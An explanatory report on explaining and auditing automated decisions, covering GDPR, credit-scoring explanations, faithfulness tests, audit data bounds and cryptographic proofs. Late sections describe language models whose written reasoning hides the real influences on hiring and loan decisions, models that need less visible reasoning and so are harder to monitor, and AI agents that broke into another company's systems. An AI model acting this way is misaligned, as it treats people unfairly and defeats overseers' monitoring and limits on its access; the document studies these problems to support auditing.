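The experts did not agree that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Several found the charts hard to read and doubted that an average customer could understand them. They mostly wanted plain text alongside any chart, and some wanted the bank to justify its criteria as well as describe them. Whether the model had been right about the customer made little difference to their answers.

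One expert liked that DiCE's counterfactual explanations let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought the explanations would please customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but said that DiCE did not help to assess the risk of discrimination.

The exact split of opinion means little because there were so few experts and the bank was invented. The distinction they drew is still important. The Court of Justice has since suggested that a company may satisfy the GDPR by telling people how the result would have changed with different data, and a company could do that while leaving discrimination undetected.

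The experts disagreed about the best format, and ordinary users do too. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes a test of online symptom checkers in which people preferred different explanations and wanted some control over what they saw. One of the legal experts recommended a short answer with more detail on request, which would suit more people than any fixed format.

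### Do explanations help people notice unfair treatment?

Early evidence favoured individual explanations. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 online workers to judge a simple model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers had trained it on the COMPAS records, with race as one of the inputs. Each worker rated six predictions for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7. In two of the six, changing the defendant's race could reverse the prediction.

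Each worker saw one of four styles of explanation, two system-level and two individual. Workers given individual explanations distinguished more sharply between predictions that depended on race and those that didn't. The most effective style was counterfactual, such as a statement that the model would have predicted no reoffending if the defendant had been white. It did significantly better than a system-level summary of each input's influence, though some other comparisons were of borderline significance.

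Learning from a counterfactual explanation that race had decided a case lowered ratings only among workers who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of the workers considered it fair or were neutral.

The task was also easier than most real ones, because race was an input and could be listed in the explanation. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model uses a proxy instead. They had 350 people predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a deliberately biased model that recommended approving 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised women's colleges. In both versions, some also got a chart of how each input had affected the recommendation.

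When participants could see gender, the chart helped them notice that the model was unfair. When they saw the university instead, the chart made no significant difference. In both versions, participants with the chart approved fewer women than those without it. Some began to weigh the colleges as the model did, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

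The researchers then told participants that the model approved women much less often than men, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. This helped people with charts of the university model recognise the unfairness and approve women more often. But it only offset the harm the charts had done, leaving their decisions no fairer than those of people who had received neither a chart nor the extra information. Some participants still deferred to the model, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

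The refused applicant is in much the same position as the participants who saw only a university. Even if she knows her address counted against her, she would need system-level information about who lives in the listed districts to suspect discrimination.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, gave system-level information of this kind to people making decisions. Forty-eight participants decided whether to grant parole, first alone, then with an AI recommendation, and then with a recommendation plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias and each input's contribution to it. The average gap between a participant's refusal rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points alone, 19 with recommendations and 14 with the chart added. The gap between men and women fell from 23 to 19 to 12. Daish and colleagues concluded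 that the chart had made decisions fairer.

That conclusion is doubtful. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction. Chance alone makes gaps measured this way larger in small samples. Tossing a coin for every candidate would produce average gaps of 27, 20 and 14 points, almost exactly the results for ethnicity. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but they do not explain why their results match chance so closely. They also generated the charts at random, so the charts contained no real information about a model.

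The loan experiment is therefore the better guide for now, and it suggests that explanations alone will not expose a proxy. None of these studies tested people who had been refused something themselves, and such people might look harder for signs of unfairness.

### The case against explaining decisions to individuals

Some scholars doubt that the people affected should get these explanations at all. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) begin with the reasons why the law so often requires judges and officials to explain themselves. They identify four:

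- Having to give reasons makes people decide more carefully.
- Reasons help the person affected to appeal.
- Giving reasons respects both sides as people capable of reasoning.
- People accept a decision more readily when they know the reasons for it.

They argue that explanations of AI decisions fail to achieve most of this, and they question whether a machine can show respect. The prospect of a later explanation does not make a model more careful. Methods such as SHAP produce clues that an expert has to interpret, and few refused applicants could use them in an appeal. The company and the applicant also have opposing interests, which gives the company a motive to choose a convenient explanation.

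They think explanations achieve the remaining aim, acceptance, too well. They note that language models can write convincing explanations for false answers, and people may trust a fluent explanation even when it is wrong. Other research also suggests that explanations increase acceptance. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they got clear, individual reasons, whether a person or a machine had made it. A lender could therefore appear fairer by giving such reasons, without treating anyone more fairly.

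Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024, *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*) expect companies to treat a legal duty to provide explanations as "box-ticking" if the law doesn't say what counts as a good one.

Several of these objections have good replies. The people who build and run a model feel pressure to justify it, even though the model itself does not. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect the effect to be small. It may be larger when the explanation is embarrassing. If the invented lender had to tell applicants that their address had lowered their score by three points, its managers would have a reason to ask whether they could defend the rule.

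The complaint that explanations are only clues applies to approximations of complex models, whereas a lender that uses a short formula can give the exact reasons for its decision. Chung and colleagues themselves approve of the US rule that lenders must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. They consider the rule workable because it covers a narrow field, and they read it as excluding models whose main factors the lender cannot isolate.

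Customers can contest a decision even if they do not understand the explanation, as one of the legal experts in the study by State and colleagues pointed out. Another said that customers at least learn from it where to inquire further. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, CK could see without the formula that a very good score did not fit with a refusal.

The danger of misplaced acceptance is harder to address. An applicant who receives a plausible but incomplete reason cannot tell what is missing. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that they have no alternative to offer. Someone else could partly remedy this by comparing the explanations that many people receive.

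### What a pile of refusals reveals

Suppose the invented lender receives 1,000 applications from each group. It tells everyone it refuses how many more years in the job they would have needed, and nothing else. An auditor collects all 775 explanations, along with each person's income, years in the job and address:

| Group | Income | Years in job | In a listed district? | People refused | Extra years needed | Would another address have been enough? |
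|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | No | 225 | 3 | – |
| A | 4 | 1 | Yes | 25 | 6 | No |
| A | 6 | 1 | Yes | 25 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 3.5 | 1 | No | 125 | 4 | – |
| B | 3.5 | 1 | Yes | 125 | 7 | No |
| B | 3.5 | 7 | Yes | 125 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 5.5 | 1 | Yes | 125 | 3 | Yes |

The lender has not mentioned the district to anyone, so the auditor does not have the last column. But the first two rows reveal the rule. Among people with the same income and time in the job, those in listed districts need six more years in the job instead of three. Living in a listed district must therefore count against an applicant as much as having three fewer years in the job. No applicant could have worked this out from one explanation.

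If the lender did tell people when a different address would have been enough to get the loan, the auditor could measure how much the district deduction contributes to the gap in approvals. A different address would have been enough for 25 applicants in group A and 250 in group B, or 2.5% and 25% of each group's applicants. The difference of 22.5 percentage points is the entire gap. This matches the result of the earlier test of deleting the deduction, because both measure who would have got the loan without it.

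However, to calculate those percentages, the auditor needs to know how many people from each group applied, which the refusals do not show. Group B accounts for 65% of the refusals, but that could also happen if more of its members applied. Refusal notices can expose a rule, but measuring the disparity also requires information on approved applicants.

### How explanations can shorten an audit

An auditor with query access can choose which cases to submit, and may need fewer of them if each result comes with an explanation. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many fewer for an auditor testing whether a model is sensitive to a particular input. A model is sensitive to an input if changing only that input changes the result in at least one case.

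Without explanations, the auditor can try pairs at random. If 1% of all pairs get different results, they need to try about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one that does.

With counterfactual explanations, a single query is enough for any linear model, meaning one that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. This is because the closest case with the opposite result always lies in the direction set by the weights:

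closest counterfactual − original case = a constant × the weights

An input with a weight of zero stays the same, and every other input changes. For the refused applicant, the closest counterfactual adds 0.43 to her income and 0.21 years to her time in the job, and moves her 64% of the way out of the listed district. Together these changes are worth exactly 3 points. Because the district value has changed, the auditor knows that the model uses it.

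The applicant could not act on this answer, because moving 64% of the way out of a district is impossible. She would prefer one realistic change, such as three more years in her job, but that would show the auditor only that the model uses time in the job. The result for linear models depends on an explanation that changes every relevant input at once, so it is a poor guide to what auditors can learn from explanations written for customers.

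Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor describes a range of cases that get the same result, such as all applicants with one year in the job and an income below 4.5. Yadav and colleagues prove that anchors can be entirely truthful without reducing the number of queries an auditor needs. Typical anchors did better in their experiments. To learn a linear model of census records to a given accuracy, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries with anchors as without them.

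For a decision tree, the explanation is the series of questions that led to the result. The auditor changes one answer at a time to explore other branches, and stops when the input in question appears. In the worst case this means going through the whole tree, but the average was much lower. These are the results for the deepest trees in the experiments:

| Data | Input tested | Points in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries without |
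|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | Type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

These savings depend on the developer answering truthfully, and checking the explanations takes further queries. The auditor must also know what type of model they are auditing. Even then, the method shows only that an input can affect a result.

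### Pooling access requests: OpenSCHUFA

People outside a company can rarely submit invented cases, but they can share what the company must tell them about themselves. In 2018 two non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, tried this with SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. Through their project, OpenSCHUFA, they asked people to request a free copy of their record and donate it. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 of the records.

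They found people with poor scores whose records contained no negative entries, such as unpaid debts. They also found that the same person could get noticeably different scores from different versions of SCHUFA's formula. Someone who saw only their own record might have taken either result for a one-off mistake.

The project could not reconstruct the formula, because the records contained people's data and scores but not the weights that connected them. It also could not determine how common the problems were among the millions of people SCHUFA scores, because the donors were volunteers, and people with surprising scores may have been more likely to take part.

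If everyone the invented lender refused donated their record, but only one in ten of those it approved did, the approval rates among donors would be 21% for group A and 9% for group B. The ratio between them would be 0.44 instead of the true 0.69. The comparison would be distorted even though people in the two groups are equally willing to donate after the same result.

Access requests have one advantage over refusal notices, because approved people can make them too. A similar project could now ask for more than OpenSCHUFA did, since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment entitles people to an explanation of the procedure a company actually applied to them. Campaigners could look for data donors with nearly identical records and different results, as in the first two rows of the lender's refusals. They could make that comparison without a representative sample, but measuring the gap between groups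 requires one, so the auditor still needs the lender's own records for that.

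## Checking whether an explanation is true

Pooled explanations help an auditor only if they are faithful. The invented lender has so far given true explanations, but suppose it blamed every refusal on too much debt. That would be false, because debt is not one of its three inputs, but few applicants could tell.

### What faithfulness means

The debt explanation would be plausible, because lenders often refuse people with large debts. It would also be stable, because similar applicants would get the same reason. But it could still fail to match what the model does. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) that an explanation can seem plausible and still fail to capture a model's reasoning. They compared three explanation methods on 32 datasets and measured faithfulness separately from robustness to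 small changes in the data.

Unstable explanations are a useful warning. If a tool gives two different explanations of the same decision, at least one of them is probably inaccurate. But faithful explanations for two similar people can also differ sharply, because the model may treat those people differently.

According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), a good explanation method describes how the model reaches its prediction even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. A faithful explanation will therefore include the lender's district rule even if the rule has nothing to do with repayment. The explanation doesn't establish whether the lender can justify the rule.

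### Tests of faithfulness can conflict

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight of them, which fall into three groups:

- The numbers in the explanation should predict how the score changes when the inputs change.
- Changing the inputs that the explanation names should move the score a lot.
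- Keeping only the named inputs should preserve the score, or changing the others should leave it alone.

Shanklin and colleagues show that tests from different groups can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think this happens because explanations are usually ambiguous. For example, "Your credit history mattered" could mean that a better history would have changed the score, or that this history was enough to produce the score.

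Their main case is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile, then names the largest parts. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination:

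| Fact about the applicant | Fall in risk score if only this changed | Part assigned by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy use of credit limits | 4 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the enquiries, although correcting either of the other facts would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking facts by the effect of changing each one alone can also leave out facts that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is present, and both are present, changing one makes no difference, so neither would appear in the notice.

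Auditors can avoid much of this trouble by writing down the claim before testing it. Someone has to define "important" before they can check "her address was important", but they can check "she would have got the loan with an address outside the listed districts" with a single query.

### Why reasonable methods disagree

Explanation methods conflict for much the same reason. LIME, one of the most widely used, submits invented cases close to the applicant's own and fits a weighted sum to the model's answers. Its weights describe how the score responds to small changes, while SHAP divides the distance between the applicant's score and the average. For the refused applicant with 9 points, a simple version of LIME and SHAP would give these results:

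| Input | LIME weight | SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 per €10,000 | +1.5 |
| Years in job | +1 per year | −3.0 |
| Listed district | −3 | −2.1 |

The LIME and SHAP explanations are both entirely faithful to the lender's formula, but they rank the factors differently. LIME puts the district first and years in the job last, while SHAP puts years in the job first and income last.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement of this kind is not evidence of error. It recommends confirming that both methods explain the same output and group the inputs in the same way, then comparing their reference points and how they fill in missing inputs, and finally checking that each has used enough samples. An auditor should treat a remaining difference as real only if the methods pass all of these checks.

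Few practitioners seem to work this way. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US companies, 21 of whom said they often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. It also compares six explanation methods on a neural network trained on the COMPAS records. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, one method's ranking of the inputs partly reversed the other's for some defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on German credit data with 20 inputs than on the COMPAS data with seven, and tended to be greater for a neural network than for a simple regression.

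A second group of 25 people, about half of them academics, then had to choose between conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent the method was. Another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition, a test of plausibility. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring something like faithfulness.

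More recent results on credit data show milder disagreement. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model to predict loan default from 32,581 applications and found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs. However, the two methods' rankings agreed so weakly that the agreement could be due to chance. An auditor could reasonably use such lists to decide which inputs to investigate, but not to state which one mattered most.

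Researchers also differ on how much weight to give agreement between methods. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, whereas *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that findings about one method should not be extended to others. Agreement between methods with different assumptions is some evidence that an explanation is true, but that evidence is much weaker if the methods share a flaw, such as filling in missing inputs with impossible combinations.

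Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model on 20 datasets. When two models made the same prediction, at least one of their three most important inputs differed in 76.8% of cases. In one example, sex was among the top three for a regression but not for a model built from decision trees. Each explanation can be faithful to its own model, so an auditor who explains a stand-in for the deployed model may wrongly clear or condemn the deployed one.

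Average faithfulness can also hide differences between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found significant gender differences in the quality of explanations from every method it tested, and recommends checking each subgroup separately. For example, the two-part rule that summarised the lender's model earlier was much less accurate for group B.

### How much data a check needs

A company under audit can make its explanations misleading, so an auditor needs checks that do not depend on the company's good faith. The simplest would be to collect the decisions and explanations many people have received and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases this requires.

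They define an individual explanation as a region and a simple rule. The region is a set of cases around the person's own, and the rule is supposed to give the same results as the model for everyone in it. An explanation is inaccurate to the extent that it fails to do so:

error of one explanation = share of cases in its region where the rule and the model give different results

explainability loss = share of people whose explanation has an error at or above a chosen limit

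Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that it turns down people with only one year in the job. The region this explanation covers is everyone with one year in the job, or half of all applicants. The lender approves 35% of the applicants in that region, so the explanation has an error of 35%. An auditor with 200 pooled decisions would find about 100 in the region, and about 35 of those would contradict the explanation. If the lender added "and an address in a listed district", the region would shrink to 15% of applicants and the error would fall to zero.

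Both regions are large enough to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the explanations' locality as the share of the population in the smallest region. If each explanation covers one case in a million, a pool of 100,000 cases will contain an average of 0.1 other cases in its region. About nine explanations in ten would have no other case to compare with, and a single match would be weak evidence of how often the rule fails.

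The paper proves that no clever statistics can get around this. Leaving out constants and a small correction, the two bounds are:

cases needed by any auditor ≥ 1 ÷ (ε × λ)

cases that are enough = 1 ÷ ε₂² + 1 ÷ (λ × γ² × ε₁²)

Here λ is the locality, γ is the limit on an explanation's error, ε₁ is the leeway on that limit, ε₂ is the leeway on the final estimate, and ε is the larger leeway. With fewer cases than the lower bound, any auditing procedure gives the wrong result at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. This is true even for very simple explanations that each predict one result throughout a box-shaped region. The upper bound comes from a procedure that splits the cases in two and tests the explanations in one part against the decisions in the other. When regions are small, halving the smallest one roughly doubles the data needed in both bounds.

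Regions can shrink very quickly as inputs are added. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple population in which any explanation based on a weighted sum, for certain people, must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most this share of the population:

largest possible region = 3^(1 − number of inputs)

With 14 inputs, that is about one case in 1.6 million.

This is a constructed example, and the paper does not measure regions in real credit or welfare systems. Its conclusion that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations" is therefore too strong for a model like the invented lender's. The paper acknowledges that anchors, which are designed to cover as many cases as possible, may be checkable on tables with few inputs. The warning is much more convincing for a bank whose model has hundreds of inputs.

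The result also does not cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a rule. It assumes that the auditor sees only decisions and explanations for randomly drawn cases, and cannot choose cases or examine the model. Passing the check would not make an explanation trustworthy, because an explanation that matches the model could still mislead in some other way.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about Shapley values with a different argument in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask whether an explanation lets people rule out any way the system might decide other cases that they couldn't rule out from the decision alone. Exact Shapley values don't allow this for decision trees of unlimited depth, no matter how many people pool theirs. Counterfactual explanations allow it only if they are guaranteed to be the closest possible,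 and practical software doesn't guarantee that. Both limits apply even when the company is honest.

The standard is strict because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. An auditor who accepts 95% confidence may learn more. Günther and colleagues also show that the same explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple, for example that its trees have a limited depth. An auditor should therefore ask for verified facts about a model's complexity along with its explanations.

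### Letting the auditor choose the cases

The main obstacle in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's setting is that few cases turn up in the tiny region a rule covers. An auditor with query access can create cases there. If the rule is wrong for 5% of the cases in its region, about 60 random queries in that region give a 95% chance of finding a contradiction. This works only if the cases resemble real applicants and the system processes the auditor's queries the same way as everyone else's.

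Auditors can also fix the method, reference point and number of samples beforehand, then run the explanation tool themselves on their own data. This lets them check the company's explanations against their own instead of having to trust them. The data should include enough people from each group, or the results will mostly describe the majority.

Auditors can't check everything, and if they test only the inputs an explanation names, they will miss any that it omits. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this problem with five language models and four sets of test questions. Reserving a small share of the checks for inputs chosen independently of the explanation removed the incentive to leave things out, without increasing the total number of checks. For the lender, this would mean always testing the district, whatever reasons the refusal notices give.

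### Examining the model itself

Auditors with access to a model can calculate explanations directly from its weights and catch some false answers that queries would miss. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditing programs could detect developers who report the model's answer to a different case. They measured how often a program ranked a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Programs that saw only the final yes-or-no result did no better than guessing (50%), however many queries they had. On average, seeing the raw score raised this to about 58%, and seeing all the model's internal layers raised it to about 69%.

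An auditor with a working copy of the model could do better by running the same case through it and comparing the results. But auditors seldom get a copy unless the law requires it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers still decide whether outsiders get access to the most advanced AI systems, and often allow only queries. *Access Denied* (2025) traces many disputes over audit methods to limited access, so when a company withholds its model and then criticizes the auditor's method, the problem is partly a result of the company's own decision.

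### Testing the tool on known answers

Model access does not help if the auditor's own tool is unreliable. The auditor can check the tool by running it on a model whose workings are already known. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides handmade models for this purpose, each with a known correct explanation. The invented lender's formula could also serve as a test. A SHAP tool should reproduce the average contributions calculated earlier, and any large difference would point to a fault in the tool or its settings.

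*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates errors from the explanation method from errors that may come from the model. In eight artificial scenarios, it first applies each method to the true formula, so any mistake must come from the method. It then trains three types of model on noisy data from the same formula and applies the methods to those models. Additional errors may come from the model, which can learn patterns that the formula does not contain. The paper also reruns each explanation ten times with different background data to measure stability.

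Planted cases show only that a tool works on models like those tested. A tool that handles three independent inputs may fail on 300 correlated ones, so the test models should have input correlations and combined effects similar to those the auditor expects. Real models need a different kind of check, such as FinRegLab's reweighting tests, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance.

### Tying the audited model to the deployed one

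A company may update its model after handing over a copy, or run several versions at once. An auditor can use logs to check whether the audited copy made the decisions in question. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes between records of the system in use, which a business customer may hold, and the model's weights and saved versions, which usually stay with the developer. An auditor needs both to match the records to a version of the model.

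The company could record the model version, the inputs and the result for each decision. It could also give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each version, which is a short code calculated from the model file. If the file changes, so does the code. The auditor would then rerun a random sample of logged decisions on the audited copy. If 1% of the results did not match, 300 reruns would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

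This assumes that the log is complete and that nobody has altered it. Auditors can test this by asking some applicants for their decision letters and comparing them with the log. An entry that is missing or doesn't match the letter would itself be an audit finding.

### Trade secrets and confidential access

Companies have legitimate reasons to resist these checks. A model may be valuable to competitors, and its training data may contain personal information. Goyal and colleagues point out that even queries can reveal characteristics of a model or parts of its training data. Someone who knew that the invented lender adds up its inputs, and could see the scores, would need only four queries to recover the formula.

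Secrecy is a reason to control who sees the model and what they may publish, but not to leave explanations unchecked. One option is inspection on the company's premises. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from the evaluation organisation METR then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

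The right to remove information protected OpenAI's secrets. The limits on questions and queries restricted what the investigators could find out, which harms an audit much more. Anyone negotiating confidential access should settle separately what they may examine and what they may publish. Another option is to embed evaluators inside the company for longer, with extensive access. Goyal and colleagues contrast these evaluators with a larger group of outside auditors who see less but are more independent.

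A company can reduce the need to show anyone its model by running it in secure hardware, which isolates a calculation and certifies which program ran. According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), this works at nearly normal speed but requires trust in the hardware. A company can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. These proofs give stronger guarantees than secure hardware but require much more computation.

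Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied these proofs to LIME explanations:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. An applicant submits their data, and the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof.
3. The applicant's software checks that the bank calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model.

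The bank and the applicant each supply part of a random number that determines which invented cases LIME uses, so neither can choose the cases alone. In tests on three standard datasets, including two on credit, a standard LIME proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. A version that explains the nearest point where the decision changes took nearly five minutes.

At 1.5 minutes each, 10,000 decisions a day would take 250 hours of computing on a server like the one in the tests. A bank might be able to afford that, but the tests used tiny models, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the forests. The proof must also cover the model's outputs for the 300 invented cases used in each explanation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) develops ways to prove, with less computation,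 that a committed model produced an output, which could make larger models practical.

A valid proof shows that the bank ran the agreed method on the committed model, but not that LIME describes that model well. Yadav and colleagues list faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation as further requirements. The hypothetical lender could prove that it computed every explanation correctly and still approve far fewer applicants from group B than from group A.

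## Language models that make or advise on decisions

Shuffling, partial dependence and Shapley values are all designed for data in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each input. Employers increasingly use language models to screen CVs, whose text is not divided into columns.

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. An employer can give it a job description, a candidate's CV and an instruction to answer yes or no to whether the candidate should be interviewed. Everything the model receives, including the instruction, is called the prompt. The employer can then act on the answer or pass it to a recruiter as advice.

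Software can treat each word of a CV as an input and calculate its contribution, but the result is hard to use. Experience, for example, is spread over job titles, dates and descriptions, so no single word represents it. Deleting or swapping words often produces text that nobody would write, a problem similar to the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example. Clues to a protected characteristic are also spread across the text. A first name, a pronoun and a women's football team can each reveal a candidate's sex, so changing one leaves the others. The prompt also contains text that isn't about the candidate, such as a description of the employer, which can change how the model treats different groups.

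Auditors can also draw evidence from the reasons the model writes, the values it computes internally, and its answers to altered applications.

### The model's stated reasons

Language models can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, so nothing guarantees that it reflects how the model reached its answer. It still looks like an explanation of a decision about one person, and an employer could paste it into a rejection letter.

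Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on 111 real CVs from the IT sector. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked the models whether to interview each one. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With a simple prompt, interview rates differed between groups by at most about 2 percentage points.

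They then made the prompt more realistic. Some versions added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and others told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting those phrases left the gaps about the same size.

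Asking three leading commercial models for written reasoning removed the racial gap in their decisions, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% limit. A keyword search and a review by another language model found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name reversed its decision on 63 CVs, and its reasoning never acknowledged the name's effect.

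Karvonen and Marks had decided in advance to look at race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search so that it could also find influences nobody had thought of:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts, and show a language model three from each. It proposes traits that might affect the decision.
2. For each trait, have a language model write two versions of every application, one that emphasises the trait and one that removes it. Another model discards traits whose two versions also differ in other ways.
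3. Submit both versions to the audited model and keep the pairs in which the decision changes.
4. Drop the trait if the model's reasoning cites it in more than 30% of those pairs.
5. Repeat on larger samples, dropping traits that are unlikely to show an effect, and apply a stricter statistical threshold the more traits there are to test.

The size of an influence is:

effect = (applications accepted only with the trait − applications accepted only without it) ÷ all applications

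The remaining traits influence the model's decisions, but it mostly doesn't mention them. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, or about 90 applications.

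Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models and three tasks. Every influence in this table raised the chance of acceptance:

| Task | Applications | Unmentioned influences, with the number of models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Being a woman (5), a name associated with Black people (5), speaking Spanish (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | Being a woman (5), good English (3), a formal tone (2), belonging to an ethnic minority (2), belonging to a minority religion (1) |
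| University admissions | 1,500 | Belonging to an ethnic minority (4), being a woman (3) |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. About a third of the estimates have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so an auditor shouldn't rely on any single estimate. The pattern across the estimates is much more convincing, because every effect of sex favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority.

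An auditor would most easily miss the findings on language. Good English and a formal tone are not protected characteristics, but either could be a proxy for national origin. Only one model favoured Spanish speakers, and it did so for a job whose description mentioned no language. Arcuschin and colleagues describe each result as a candidate for further audit rather than a finding of discrimination, since some unmentioned influences may be legitimate.

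To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one model to favour or penalise certain traits. The search found 85% of these planted biases. However, it can only find traits proposed in the first step, and by design it excludes any that the audited model's reasoning mentions. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, had few unmentioned influences partly because its reasoning commented on applicants' backgrounds so often. In loan cases, the reasoning sometimes called those backgrounds irrelevant, which the method still counts as a mention. An auditor should therefore test mentioned traits as well, because a trait can still affect the decision even if the reasoning mentions it or calls it irrelevant.

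A language model's stated reasons can give an auditor grounds for suspicion, but a trait they don't mention may still have influenced the decision. An employer or lender that copied these reasons into its letters would also risk breaking the Court of Justice's rule that an explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied".

The problem may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a recent model from Anthropic, which develops Claude, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Both findings concern AI safety in general, not hiring, but a model needs little written reasoning to make a yes-or-no decision on a CV.

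### Finding and neutralising a direction

An auditor with access to the model can examine how it gets from the CV to its answer. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates that list at every layer. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers. For example, moving an activation along the direction for sex makes it more typical of texts about women or of texts about men, depending on which way it moves.

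Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions for race and gender with short invented scenarios that differed in the person's demographic details. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

direction = (average activation for group 1 − average activation for group 2) ÷ usual variation of each number

They scaled the result to a length of 1. An activation's position along the direction is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The neutral point is halfway between the two groups' average positions. While the model reads a CV, the method moves every activation to that point:

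new activation = old activation − (old position − neutral point) × direction

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, which vary equally, and the averages were (4, 1) for one group and (2, 1) for the other. The direction separating the groups would be (1, 0), and the neutral point would be 3, midway between the groups' averages on the first number. An activation of (3.6, 5) would become (3, 5), with only the first number changed.

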